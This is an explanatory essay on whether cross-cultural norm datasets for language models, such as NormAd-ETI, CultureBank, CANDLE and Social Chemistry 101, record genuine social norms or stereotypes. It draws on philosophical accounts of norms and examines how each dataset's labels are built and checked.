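# Cross-cultural norm datasets for language models: do they record norms or stereotypes?

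## Norms, stereotypes and what a norm dataset contains

A cross-cultural norm dataset is a collection of statements about proper behaviour, or of short situations with a verdict on each, with every entry labelled by country or group. Researchers use these datasets to test and train language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. The entries mostly concern everyday conduct, such as how to greet an elder, whether to take a gift to dinner, and when to remove one's shoes. Some come from communities' accounts of their own customs, others from the judgements of paid annotators, who label material for research projects. Whether such entries record norms or stereotypes is disputed. An invented entry, "people in country X do not tip", shows why the question is hard to settle.

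Someone who says this may be reporting a habit. Perhaps restaurants in X add service to the bill, so diners pay it and leave nothing more. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls this kind of pattern a custom. According to a review of her *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people following a custom each act for their own reasons and happen to act alike, as when everyone in a group eats the same food because everyone likes it. The speaker may instead be reporting a rule, where a tip embarrasses the waiter and the diner's companions will say so. Or the speaker may mean that people from X are stingy, and expect the next diner from X to be stingy too.

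Watching people in restaurants would not settle which reading is right. When a prohibition works, nobody sees the forbidden act, so an observer cannot tell whether people refrain because of the prohibition or for some other reason, as Bicchieri (2006) points out in *The Rules We Live By*. The observer has to find out what they believe and expect. An absence of tipping is hard to interpret because people need no rule to keep their money. The right reading can also change over time. Bicchieri writes in *Norms in the Wild* that a custom may become a social norm and a norm may revert to a custom, and gives the white wedding dress as an example.

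### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people in it approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that the two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of, but that they influence people differently. A descriptive norm gives evidence about what is sensible ("everyone does it"), while an injunctive norm works through the prospect of sanctions, which here means any penalty others impose for breaking a norm, from a frown to exclusion.

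Their first experiment shows that descriptive and injunctive norms can differ. The experimenters put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. They alternated between a clean floor and a littered one in two-hour blocks. On the littered floor 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean floor. When visitors had just seen a team member drop a handbill, the figures were 54% and 6%, compared with 32% and 14% when the team member had only walked past. The gap widened by a statistically significant amount, but the fall from 14% to 6% was not significant on its own. The surrounding society strongly disapproves of littering. The entry "people here do not litter" would therefore be correct as an injunctive norm whatever the state of the garage, but wrong as a descriptive norm when the floor was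 littered.

### Two accounts of what makes a rule a social norm

From here on, "social norm" means a rule of behaviour that people in a group expect one another to follow and may enforce with approval or disapproval. Philosophers want a more exact account of what has to be true of a group for it to have such a rule.

Bicchieri's answer is the most influential. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

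1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to conform to R in those situations, on condition that
   - they believe that enough people in P conform (the empirical expectation), and
   - they believe that enough people in P think they ought to conform, and may be ready to sanction them if they do not (the normative expectation).

The phrase "on condition that" distinguishes norms from habits and personal convictions. Suppose a diner in X leaves no tip. If she would start tipping on learning that everyone else does, or that nobody minds, her conduct depends on a norm. If she would go on as before, it is a habit or a personal conviction, like brushing one's teeth, which people do whatever their neighbours do. If only the empirical expectation matters to her, Bicchieri calls it a descriptive norm instead, as Kelly and Davis note in *Social Norms and Human Normative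 Psychology*.

Under this definition, a norm can exist without anyone following it, because enough people need only prefer to conform if their expectations were met. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who, according to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, mended leaking roofs at night so that no one could put them in debt by offering help. They had a norm of reciprocity but avoided situations that would trigger it, so a dataset that recorded only their behaviour would have missed the norm.

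The expectations can also be false. In the early 1970s, interviewers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it makes insiders' reports harder to rely on. A landlord who told a dataset builder that "landlords here disapprove of unmarried couples" would have been wrong about his colleagues' opinions but might still have been right about the norm, since on Bicchieri's account shared beliefs about other people's opinions help keep a norm in place.

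Bicchieri's definition is also narrower than ordinary usage. She reserves "social norm" for situations in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, and she classes rules of etiquette and traffic rules as conventions, which people follow because they want to do as others do. A rule that diners should tip would count as a social norm, since tipping costs money, but a rule about which hand to use when passing the salt probably would not. By that standard, much of what norm datasets contain is convention. The broader sense adopted above covers both social norms and conventions.

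*Explaining Norms* (2013), by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, gives a rival account that leaves out both conduct and preference. According to Gaus's (2014) review of the book, they hold that a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that this is so. Normative attitudes include beliefs about what one ought to do, expectations of others, and reactions such as blame. In their view, norms exist to make people accountable to one another, in the sense that others acquire a recognised right to determine how one is to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) says that, for Brennan and his co-authors, this accountability distinguishes norms from other social practices.

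*Explaining Norms* defends the account with invented cases, two of which Henderson (2014) retells in his review of the book. In one, a group of friends has lunch at Imelda's Inn every day at noon. They enjoy it, they dislike rules, and nobody would reproach a friend who stayed away, so they have a practice but no norm. In the other, the "Moldovans" all think it is wrong to urinate in a public swimming pool and disapprove of anyone who does, but they do it themselves and feel guilty. They have a norm but no corresponding practice. The same distinction applies to tipping in restaurants. Diners who never tip but wouldn't mind if a friend did have a practice without a norm, while diners who condemn tipping but tip anyway have a norm without a practice.

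The case aimed at Bicchieri is weaker. The "Philanthropians" judge that everyone must give half their income to the poor and disapprove of those who give less, yet they have no preference for giving, conditional or otherwise, and do not care what others do with their money. Brennan and his co-authors count this as a norm without the preferences that Bicchieri requires. Henderson doubts that the case is coherent, since it is hard to disapprove of people's conduct while not caring about it. He also finds accountability an odd candidate for the function of norms, like saying that cars are for automotive transport. Gaus objects that disapproving of people's conduct does not amount to holding them accountable for it. He disapproves of eating sushi, for example, but does not hold its fans to account. He adds that experiments support some surprising predictions of Bicchieri's model, and he values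 this more than a perfect fit with how English speakers use the word "norm".

The dispute is still open. In *What are social norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) reject both accounts because both start from attitudes. In their example, each member of a group separately dreams that the others expect something of them. They all wake up believing it, expect the same of each other and act on it. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these people have the attitudes but no norm, because they haven't communicated any expectations to each other. They base norms on communication instead, such as tutting at people who stand on the left of a London Underground escalator.

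For a dataset builder, the differences between Bicchieri and Brennan matter less than what they share. Under both accounts, a norm exists only if people hold certain attitudes and also hold certain beliefs about each other. An annotator who answers "is this acceptable?" reports only their own attitude.

### Four tests for telling a stereotype from a norm statement

A stereotype is a generalisation about the members of a group that people apply to individuals with little regard for variation among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the "Asian student", whom people imagine as diligent, respectful and good at technical subjects. Someone who sees a student only as an "Asian student" assumes she has all these traits and treats her as interchangeable with others in the group. People also form self-stereotypes when they stop seeing themselves as individuals and start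 seeing themselves through the attributes of their group, so an insider's account can still contain stereotypes.

This definition does not require a stereotype to be false, so an entry can be true of most people in X and still work as a stereotype. Some scholars do define stereotypes as inaccurate. *On the Pervasiveness and Logical Incoherence of Defining Stereotypes as Inaccurate*, by the psychologist Lee Jussim, argues well that social scientists cannot define beliefs about groups as inaccurate and then treat their own as accurate.

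Four tests help to tell the two apart.

- Is the sentence about a situation or about people? Bicchieri's definition ties every norm to a type of situation. "In a restaurant, after paying the bill, leave nothing extra" names one. "People from X are careful with money" describes a kind of person, and it follows that person out of the restaurant.
- Does it say "ought" or "is"? What is statistically normal need not be normative, as Kelly and Davis stress. English hides the difference here, since "do not tip" can be an instruction or the second half of an observation. An "ought" is not enough by itself, because there are also prescriptive stereotypes, beliefs about what the members of a group should be like ("women should be modest").
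- Does it report variation within the group? A norm needs only a sufficiently large following, so a norm statement loses nothing by adding that a third of people under thirty disagree. The IDRInstitute, which works on intercultural communication, accepts that accurate generalisations about groups are possible and places the essence of stereotyping in the denial of individual variation.
- Does anyone use it to predict individuals? A visitor to X can use the sentence to learn what others will expect of him. A waiter abroad can use the same sentence to decide that the customer with the X passport is not worth serving well.

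A reader can apply the tests about situations and "ought" to the wording of an entry. Whether the entry reports variation depends on what the collectors asked and kept, and whether anyone uses it to make predictions about individuals depends on what users do after the dataset is released. So reading a dataset is not enough to sort its entries into norms and stereotypes.

### The parts of a norm dataset

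An entry usually has three parts: a text, a group label and a gold label. The text may be a rule of thumb (a one-sentence statement of a norm, such as "pass objects with the right hand") or a short situation, such as "After dinner in a restaurant, Ana leaves some coins on the table for the waiter." The group label is most often a country. The gold label is the answer that counts as correct, which in Ana's case is perhaps "not acceptable". Some collections have no gold labels. A corpus is any body of text that researchers have gathered for study or training, while a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with gold labels and a scoring method, so that researchers can compare models. The same collection can serve as both.

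To test a model, researchers give it the situation and the country, ask whether the behaviour is acceptable, and compare its reply with the gold label. The score is the share of replies that match. To train a model, they include the statements in its training text or adjust the model so that its replies match the gold labels more often. Training has wider effects than testing, because the model may then draw on what it learned whenever a user mentions the country.

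A country label doesn't specify whose conduct and opinions matter to a person following a norm, or which roles the norm applies to. In Bicchieri's account, a norm's population can range from a handful of people to a nation. Kelly and Davis report her later notion of a reference network, which is the people whose conduct and opinions someone takes into account when deciding whether to follow a particular norm. For a diner in X, that network may be her colleagues or her family, but it is unlikely to be the whole country. Norms also differ by role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines them as rules for various members of a group in different situations, so a host and a guest, or a man and a woman, may face different norms in the same country.

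The gold label loses more information. If 60 of 100 people in X disapprove of Ana's coins, 40 do not mind, and the builders go by majority vote, the gold label is "not acceptable". A model that outputs this label gets full marks, and one that outputs "opinions differ" gets none, although the second answer describes X better. Builders can avoid this by publishing the shares along with the verdict, but this makes scoring more complicated.

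There are three views of what cross-cultural norm datasets contain. The first is that they record norms, because people from the same society who separately give the same answer probably share an expectation. The second is that they record stereotypes, because the shared answers may reflect a picture of the society that insiders and outsiders both know. Supporters of the third view would define a norm by the cooperation or coordination problem it solves, without naming who holds it. The three camps disagree about whether the accounts in the datasets match how people in each society judge behaviour when they encounter it. They also disagree about whether a high benchmark score shows that a model understands a society's norms, or only that it can reproduce what people commonly say about that society. Finally, they disagree about whether dataset builders reason in a circle by identifying a norm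 from what a community says about itself and then checking the result against the same statement.

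## How written accounts of customs become test questions

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) introduced NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one item, Michael is at a dinner party at his friend Tom's house. He eagerly finishes his food and makes sure his plate is completely empty to show how much he enjoyed the meal. A model has to decide whether this is acceptable. The item is about etiquette in Egypt, and its gold label is "No".

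That label comes from two sentences of advice on an Australian website. A language model turned the advice into Michael's story, another model filtered the output, and people checked samples of the finished items. Few of those people came from the country in the item they checked, which affects what the label is evidence of.

### The Cultural Atlas

According to its *About* page, the website, the Cultural Atlas, began in 2016 as a joint project of the broadcaster SBS, International Education Services and Multicultural NSW, and aims to teach the Australian public about the customs of other cultures. Its Egyptian profile, *Egyptian Culture*, includes a list of rules for eating, in which Scroope tells guests to leave a small amount of food on the plate when they have finished. She explains that the leftovers symbolise abundance and compliment the host on providing so well.

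The team sets out seven steps for producing a profile in the Cultural Atlas' *Our Process*:

1. Researchers study existing sources.
2. They interview members of the community.
3. They revise the text.
4. Community members, researchers and academics review it.
5. SBS carries out a final review.
6. The profile goes online.
7. Readers send comments, and the researchers review each one and update the text where they can verify it.

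This is careful work by the standards of norm datasets, because members of a culture read the profile's claims about them before it goes online. The profile is close to a self-description, though a researcher writes it. The published account of the process omits how many people the researchers interview for each profile and what they ask. The questions matter because "What are good table manners in Egypt?" invites people to recite rules, while "What would you think of a guest who left nothing?" brings out the expectations and sanctions that Bicchieri's definition requires.

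Where the interviewees live also matters. Rao and colleagues describe the Cultural Atlas as based on extensive global interviews, but the Atlas team writes in its *FAQ* that it works with "predominantly Australian-based community members and researchers", and that some content may therefore reflect an Australian context. The Egyptian profile probably draws mainly on Egyptians in Australia.

The Atlas team attaches several warnings to its profiles. A profile describes the environment that a first-generation migrant is likely to know, and people who left their country decades ago may understand its culture differently from those who live there today. Each profile covers a country's dominant culture, and the team sorts cultures by country because Australian government records sort migrants that way. In *Indian Culture*, Scroope similarly cautions directly above the etiquette rules that each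 community in India has its own understanding of respectful behaviour.

Other warnings concern which people and customs get attention. The team concentrates on the migrants Australians are most likely to meet, who may come from particular social or economic groups, or from a religion that is small in their country of origin. For example, Scroope writes that an Egyptian in Australia is likely to be very educated and technically trained. If table manners in Egypt vary with education, the plate rule may describe only some Egyptians. The team also compares customs with Australian behaviour. According to the Cultural Atlas profile of Egypt, Australians may be uncomfortable with bending rules in business, which some Egyptians consider efficient. This approach gives writers little reason to mention customs that Egyptians and Australians share.

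The choice of countries also reflects immigration to Australia. The Atlas has more than 70 profiles, which cover the largest migrant populations in the 2016 census, and new ones generally appear in order of population size. NormAd-ETI inherits this selection.

The team also asks readers not to rely on profiles to form expectations or stereotypes about individuals. A NormAd-ETI item consists of a country, a value, a rule, a story and a label, with no field for these warnings. Rao and colleagues do acknowledge in their limitations that the Atlas captures only the dominant culture of each country.

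### From advice to gold label

Rao and colleagues took the etiquette rules for all 75 countries from the Atlas, which has about five to ten rules per country under each heading, such as eating or gift-giving. They gave the rules under one heading to GPT-4-turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, together with a label and some worked examples. The model had to write a rule of thumb, a "value" that generalises the rule, and a story of at most five sentences that ends by asking whether a character's action is acceptable. For each country and heading, the researchers asked for three stories with each of three labels:

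- "Yes" means that the character follows the rule.
- "No" means that the character disregards it.
- "Neutral" means that the story neither follows nor breaks a rule of that country. To get such stories, the researchers took rules from countries in a different cluster of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to surveys about values (a method with a flaw that affects the scores).

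For the Egyptian item, the model's rule of thumb was that guests are right to leave a little food uneaten, as a sign of plenty and of thanks, and the value was respect and appreciation for the host's effort. Both are close to Scroope's text, but the gold label goes beyond it. Scroope grades her rules. Visitors are "required" to take off their shoes before entering a home, it is impolite to point a foot at someone, and offering pork to Muslims is offensive. She describes leaving food only as a compliment, and a guest who omits a compliment has not necessarily done anything wrong. The instructions to GPT-4-turbo ignored this difference. They required the answer "No" whenever a character disregarded the rule, so omitting the compliment was labelled unacceptable.

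The item is stranger still because Michael empties his plate to show appreciation, which is also the purpose of the rule he breaks. According to the same list of Egyptian rules, taking a second helping is a compliment too, so enthusiasm for the food is welcome. The source doesn't establish whether an Egyptian host would find the empty plate rude or simply offer Michael more.

The researchers also instructed GPT-4-turbo to keep all references to nationality, place and tradition out of the story, which is why the Egyptian dinner takes place at "Tom's house". They wanted the answer to depend on the country, which they supply separately. The Cultural Atlas' *Cypriot Culture* advises guests to eat everything on the plate to show that the host provided sufficiently, which is much the same message that Egyptian guests send by leaving some food. If the country were "Cyprus" instead of "Egypt", Michael's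 behaviour would therefore follow the rule.

Two other instructions affected which customs became items. One defined a rule of thumb as an action that is appropriate in the country in question "but inappropriate in other cultures". Thanking the host, which is polite almost everywhere, does not fit that definition. GPT-4-turbo received Atlas text about one country at a time, so it had to rely on its training to decide what other cultures would find inappropriate. The other instruction was to avoid actions that involve discrimination or inequality, even where these are deeply rooted in a culture. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the benchmark leaves out some rules that people do enforce, such as restrictions on what women may do.

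The researchers then used GPT-4 to filter the stories. Over three rounds, they asked it whether each story was relevant to its rule of thumb and regenerated stories that did not match their labels, which left 2,726. For stories labelled "Yes" or "No", they then asked GPT-4 whether the rule of thumb followed from the Atlas text, and for "Neutral" stories, whether the rule was irrelevant to that text. They discarded 73 stories that failed this check, after confirming the failures by hand, and another 20 because the value was not a proper generalisation of the rule. The paper therefore reports 2,633 stories, with 943 labelled "Yes", 875 "No" and 815 "Neutral".

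To score a model, the researchers give it a story with one of three kinds of context and ask for "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For Michael's story, the contexts work as follows:

- With only the country, "Egypt", the model has to recall the custom and apply it to Michael's plate.
- With the country and the value, it also gets the hint that the custom has to do with appreciating the host's effort.
- With the rule of thumb, it only has to notice that an empty plate conflicts with a rule to leave some food.

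When the model is given the rule of thumb, the task is mostly reading comprehension, and GPT-4 matched 87.6% of the labels. Only the other two contexts require any knowledge of Egypt.

### Who checked the items

Rao and colleagues ran four checks with people. They differ in what the participants had to know.

| Purpose of the check | Items | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test GPT-4's filtering | 144 | Two Indian graduate students | Compare the rule with the Atlas text, and the value with the rule |
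| Validate the dataset | 300 | Paid online workers from the USA, Mexico and India, three per item | Compare the rule and value with the Atlas text, the story with the rule, and the label with both |
| Measure human accuracy with the rule | 480 | Two Indian graduate students | Choose a label for the story, given the rule of thumb |
| Measure human accuracy with country and value | 36 | Three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea | Choose labels for stories about their own country |

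The first three checks compare texts with each other. In the validation of 300 items, a worker in Mexico could read the Atlas's rules for eating in Egypt, GPT-4-turbo's rule and Michael's story, and confirm that they were consistent without knowing anything about Egypt. The workers, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, endorsed the items 84.2% of the time on average. Support was lowest for the link between the value and the Atlas text, which a majority endorsed for 76% of items. A majority accepted the gold label for only 87% of items, even though workers could see the rule.

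The two students who used the rule of thumb matched 95.6% of the labels. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.95, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This is good evidence that the stories are clear and that most labels follow from the rules, but it is no evidence that the rules are true of the countries.

Members of a culture judge behaviour in that culture only in the 36-item check. A majority of the three students matched the gold label on 91.6% of items, or about 33 of 36. This supports the labels for India, China and South Korea, but there were only twelve items per country, and graduate students are a narrow sample of a country's people. The students also never judged a story without seeing the value, which GPT-4-turbo had derived from the rule of thumb. For example, an Egyptian who reads "respect and appreciation for the host's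 effort" before Michael's story already has a strong hint that the question is about pleasing the host.

The students also disagreed with each other more than those who had the rule of thumb did. Kappa was about 0.74 for China and 0.73 for South Korea, but only 0.41 for India. Twelve items are too few to support a firm conclusion, although the lower agreement for India fits Scroope's caution that Indian communities differ in what they consider respectful. The benchmark keeps one label for each story whatever the level of agreement.

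Rao and colleagues compare models with a human accuracy of more than 90% in this setting. That figure comes from nine students and covers three countries, while the models answer questions about 75 countries. None of the checks recruited people from Egypt. So Michael's label depends on the interviews and reviews behind the Atlas, and on how GPT-4-turbo turned a compliment into a requirement.

### CultureBank and the agreement score

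Datasets that draw on edited sources usually present customs as plain assertions and miss differences within a group. That is the complaint with which Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, explain why they turned to social media instead. They collected 34,000 posts and 720,000 English comments from TikTok, dated between May 2019 and August 2023, under the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". They processed the comments in several steps:

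1. A small classifier picked out comments about culture. The researchers trained it on 280 examples that they had labelled themselves, and it was right about 79% of a test set. It kept about 400,000 comments.
2. Llama-2-70B, a language model from Meta, broke each comment down into fields such as the cultural group, the setting and the behaviour. Human evaluators found 82% of the test extractions correct.
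3. A clustering program grouped similar statements, such as "Japanese do not tip service staff" and "In Japan, people do not give tips". The researchers removed groups with fewer than five statements.
4. Another language model wrote one summary of each cluster.
5. The researchers calculated an agreement score for each cluster, and then removed offensive material.

This produced 11,754 entries. A similar process for Reddit, the discussion site, produced 11,236 more.

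The agreement score is the average of the values given to the statements in a cluster, rounded to one decimal place. Each statement gets a 1 if the comment agrees with the custom and a 0 if it does not, so if four of five comments agree, the score is 0.8. An optional step turns negative statements into positive ones so that opposite views can be grouped in one cluster. For example, "Japanese do not give tips" with a 1 becomes "Japanese give tips" with a 0. Among the published examples, the entry on Norwegians who eat sweets only on Saturdays scores 0.8, and the one on Australians who do not usually tip scores 0.5.

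This goes some way towards recording variation, which NormAd-ETI's single labels do not. But the people who agree are commenters on TikTok. An entry on Norwegian sweets could be based on comments from five Norwegians or from five visitors who found the habit odd, and its fields do not record which. Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets track whose perspective a statement reflects. The meaning of the ones and zeros is also unclear. The paper describes them as agreement with the cultural information, but under its printed instructions the model gives a 1 if the comment treats the behaviour as a norm and a 0 if it treats it as a taboo. A commenter may agree that people in her country do something and still consider it taboo, so the two definitions can produce different scores.

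In one test, the researchers turned the score into a gold label by asking models whether a majority of the group would agree with the behaviour and counting "Yes" as correct when the score was above 0.5. This treats an average over at least five comments as a claim about most members of a group. A model asked whether most Australians would agree that tipping is uncommon should therefore answer "No", because the score is exactly 0.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no clean threshold, and their main test does not use one. In that test, a language model writes a realistic question from an entry, GPT-4 checks whether another model's answer is consistent with the entry, and human judges compare some of the answers. For the entry on tipping in Japan, the question is which gesture expresses thanks there.

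Four annotators checked the entries themselves, but only a sample of 200. They judged 98.5% of the TikTok entries to be well formatted, 93.3% traceable and 84.5% meaningful. An entry was traceable if related information could be found somewhere on the internet. The researchers chose this standard instead of factual accuracy because the comments are people's own reports, often with nuances that are hard to verify. That difficulty is real, but traceability cannot replace accuracy, because a widespread false belief about Norwegians is as easy to find online as a true one, and often easier.

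People often post under these hashtags when something surprises or shocks them. Shi and colleagues admit that the dataset may therefore exaggerate differences and leave out ordinary customs, and they warn that this could reinforce stereotypes. The instruction to Llama-2-70B to ignore behaviour common across many cultures adds to this bias towards differences.

### Web pages, Wikipedia and travel advice

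Several other datasets start from existing online text. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) built CANDLE from a large collection of web pages. *No Culture Left Behind* (Fung, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia to build CultureAtlas, which is unrelated to the Australian Cultural Atlas. *EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023) collected etiquette advice for five world regions, and *EtiCor++* (Dwivedi, Singh and Modi, 2025) extended that collection to more countries.

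| Dataset | Source | Unit | Human check or labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANDLE | 365 million English web pages | 1.1 million sentences about a country or other region, religion or occupation, in 60,000 clusters | Paid online workers rated samples |
| CultureAtlas | 41,000 Wikipedia pages | Single statements, true or false; 10,000 in the test set | Five judges assessed ten samples from each processing step |
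| EtiCor | Government-aided websites, tour guides, magazines, tweets | 36,347 sentences, acceptable or not in a region | Manual labels for about 80% of sentences |
| EtiCor++ | EtiCor, government websites, travel blogs | 47,720 sentences, acceptable or not in a region | Manual cleaning of the texts |

To build CANDLE's collection of statements about food in different countries, Nguyen and colleagues began with 8 billion sentences and found 300 million that mention a country. Grammatical rules then selected 13 million general statements, which later steps reduced to about 8,800 clusters. The rules keep a sentence like "Germans like their currywurst" and reject "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". This makes sense for collecting general knowledge, but it discards reports of what people saw or did and keeps generalisations, and stereotypes take the same form.

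The program then ranks the clusters partly by how distinctive they are. For a cluster *c* on some topic, it calculates

distinctiveness of *c* = (sentences in all clusters on the topic) ÷ (sentences in clusters similar to *c*)

and converts the logarithm of the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about food across all countries. If 5,000 of them are about thanking the host, the ratio for that custom is 2. If 20 are about leaving food on the plate, the ratio is 500. The final ranking averages this score with three others, for frequency, for the share of nouns in the summary and for relevance to the topic. All else being equal, the plate custom ranks higher because few countries share it.

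Nguyen and colleagues asked three workers to rate the plausibility of each sampled statement from 0 to 2, and encouraged them to search the web if they were unfamiliar with it. CANDLE's cluster summaries averaged 1.50 for five well-known countries, higher than three earlier collections. In a broader sample covering 196 countries, CANDLE averaged 1.25, while statements that the language model GPT-3 had written from a short instruction averaged 1.26. The workers therefore found a model's unsourced claims about as plausible as statements from the web. Nguyen and colleagues also note that most workers on the platform come from the USA and India. The ratings for other countries therefore largely measure what sounds right to outsiders.

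CultureAtlas had a stricter but much smaller check. Its judges identified with groups in the USA, China, Korea and India, and accepted 93.2% of the final true statements and 92.0% of the false ones. Ten samples from each step give little evidence about a dataset that covers 193 countries. The guidelines also required judges to rate a true statement as poor if it was not specific to a culture, so CultureAtlas favours differences between cultures, much as CANDLE, CultureBank and NormAd-ETI do.

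To produce its false statements, Fung and colleagues gave a language model a true statement and asked for norms on the same topic "that are not true". GPT-4 then removed the absurd ones, and a web search removed any that online text supported. One invention that remained is a Bhutanese tradition of wearing robes woven with blessed threads. "False" here means that the custom does not exist, whereas "No" in Michael's case means that his conduct is unacceptable. A model can recognise the robes as fiction without knowing what people in Bhutan approve of. The web search also treats a lack of online evidence as a sign of falsehood, which is more likely to be wrong for small communities that few people write about.

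Fung and colleagues trust Wikipedia because its editors argue until they reach common ground. But Dwivedi and colleagues cite research that 93% of the active editors of English articles are of Western origin. CultureAtlas partly addresses this imbalance, since its builders also translated articles from the main language of each culture.

EtiCor is most like the Cultural Atlas, because much of its text is advice for visitors. About 20% of its sentences got their labels from opening phrases like "Do" and "Do not". The rest are labeled "acceptable" if they state a general etiquette of the region, and "non-acceptable" if they describe an act that people there frown upon. These definitions combine descriptive and injunctive norms. "Eating with bare hands is common practice here" describes what people in India do, while a warning against pouring soy sauce directly over sushi is advice about what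 visitors ought to do, yet both are labeled "acceptable". EtiCor also contains rules that NormAd-ETI's instructions would exclude, such as one that women in the Middle East and Africa should cover themselves in front of men outside the family.

The regions are very broad. The sushi rule belongs to East Asia, which in EtiCor includes Vietnam and the Philippines, and EtiCor++ puts Russia, Australia and the United States in one region. Many entries also keep a country tag, which reduces the problem. For the Middle East and Africa, however, Dwivedi and colleagues removed texts specific to certain religious and tribal practices to keep the region consistent, so the remaining texts agree with one another partly because of this filtering.

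## The case for treating agreement among members as evidence of a norm

Some builders ask people directly instead of collecting what websites and commenters have written. They trust the answers because, on both Bicchieri's and Brennan's accounts, a norm depends on members' attitudes and their beliefs about one another. Suppose everyone at Ana's table expects her to leave no coins for the waiter, and each believes the others expect it too. The rule would not exist without these expectations, so they are more than evidence of it. The members of a group are therefore the obvious people to ask about its norms, much as native speakers are the obvious people to ask about the grammar of their language. One Finnish speaker may be careless or untypical, but Finnish speakers could hardly all be wrong about Finnish grammar.

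One member's report is weak evidence of a norm. An Egyptian who says it is rude to leave your plate empty may be repeating a rule that only her grandmother enforced. If twenty Egyptians who have never met give the same answer, a shared expectation is a better explanation than coincidence.

The builders also make the practical argument that a chatbot asked about dinner in Egypt will answer whether or not anyone has collected data on Egypt. Models trained mainly on English text often lean towards the cultures that the text represents best, according to earlier studies that Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) review in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, found a slant within a single country. They asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024 what share of people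 would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, and compared the replies with those of American annotators whose age, income and family status they knew. Every model came closest to people under 40, to people who had never married and to people without children. Income showed a less consistent pattern, with eight models closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and three closest to people earning under $30,000.

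Nobody chose that default or wrote it down, whereas a norm dataset at least labels its proxy for culture. In *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) say that they use country as a proxy for regional cultural differences, and they argue that models that ignore the situation may be just as hazardous as models that draw on data like theirs. Readers can see a country label, object to it and replace it with something finer. This is a good argument for having data, but it doesn't show that any particular dataset improves on the default. A model that has learned to state a falsehood about Egypt with confidence may do worse than one that hedges.

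### Whom the builders asked, and what they asked

Like NormBank, three other well-known datasets use people's answers as evidence, but the four collect quite different kinds of answers. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected rules of thumb from American workers. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains quiz questions written and checked with people from 45 countries and regions. *BLEnD* (Myung and colleagues, 2024) gathered everyday knowledge about 16 countries.

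| Dataset | Annotators | What they had to say | People per item | What happened to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 137 workers in the USA | What share of people probably agree with a rule, and how much cultural pressure they or people they know feel | Mostly one; 50 each for 400 rules | The estimated share is itself a label |
| NormBank | English-speaking workers in the USA | In which situations a behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected | One writes, others rate a sample | The builders do not use agreement as their measure of quality |
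| CulturalBench | People with the region's nationality who mainly lived there before 18 | Which of four answers about the region are correct | Five | The builders dropped questions on which fewer than four agreed |
| BLEnD | People answering for each of 16 countries | Their own answers to everyday questions | Five | The builders applied no majority filter |

Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, a worker wrote between one and five rules of thumb, as if explaining the basics of good behaviour to a five-year-old. This produced 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". A worker then estimated what portion of people probably agree with the rule, choosing one of five ranges from "almost no one" to "universally true". Workers who disagreed with a rule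 still had to record its verdict as written, and could show their doubts only through the estimate.

Social Chemistry 101 contains beliefs about other people's opinions, which are close to what Bicchieri calls normative expectations. Its question about cultural pressure is close to a question about sanctions. Forbes and colleagues file pressure under descriptive norms, but in Cialdini's terms it points to an injunctive norm. These are better questions than "is this acceptable?", though in most cases only one person answered them. The answers also come from a narrow group. Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the USA, and Forbes and colleagues limit the dataset's scope to English-speaking cultures in North America.

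To study variation, the team had 50 workers judge each of 400 rules. Galarnyk and colleagues later measured how far the workers' estimates agreed and found a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032. Alpha is read like kappa, with 0 meaning chance agreement. It can be close to zero even when most workers choose the same answer, because it compares the disagreement about each rule with the disagreement across all the rules. This would happen if workers put nearly every rule at "75–90%". But an alpha this low does mean that the estimates hardly separate widely held rules from contested ones. Nobody can check agreement on a rule that has only one estimate.

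Galarnyk and colleagues point out that people judge the opinions of others from their own experience and often overestimate how many share their view, which may be one reason for the poor agreement. Forbes and colleagues found traces of this reliance on experience in the 400 rules. Women gave somewhat higher estimates of agreement than men, and people in cities gave somewhat higher estimates than people in rural areas, although the effects were small.

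Ziems and colleagues reversed the task by giving workers a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asking them to describe when it would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting is unexpected from the dentist, or from a patient who is still checking in. These descriptions capture how norms vary by role, which a country label misses. However, the categories mix what people do with what they approve of, since "unexpected" covers both behaviour that is forbidden and behaviour that is only rare.

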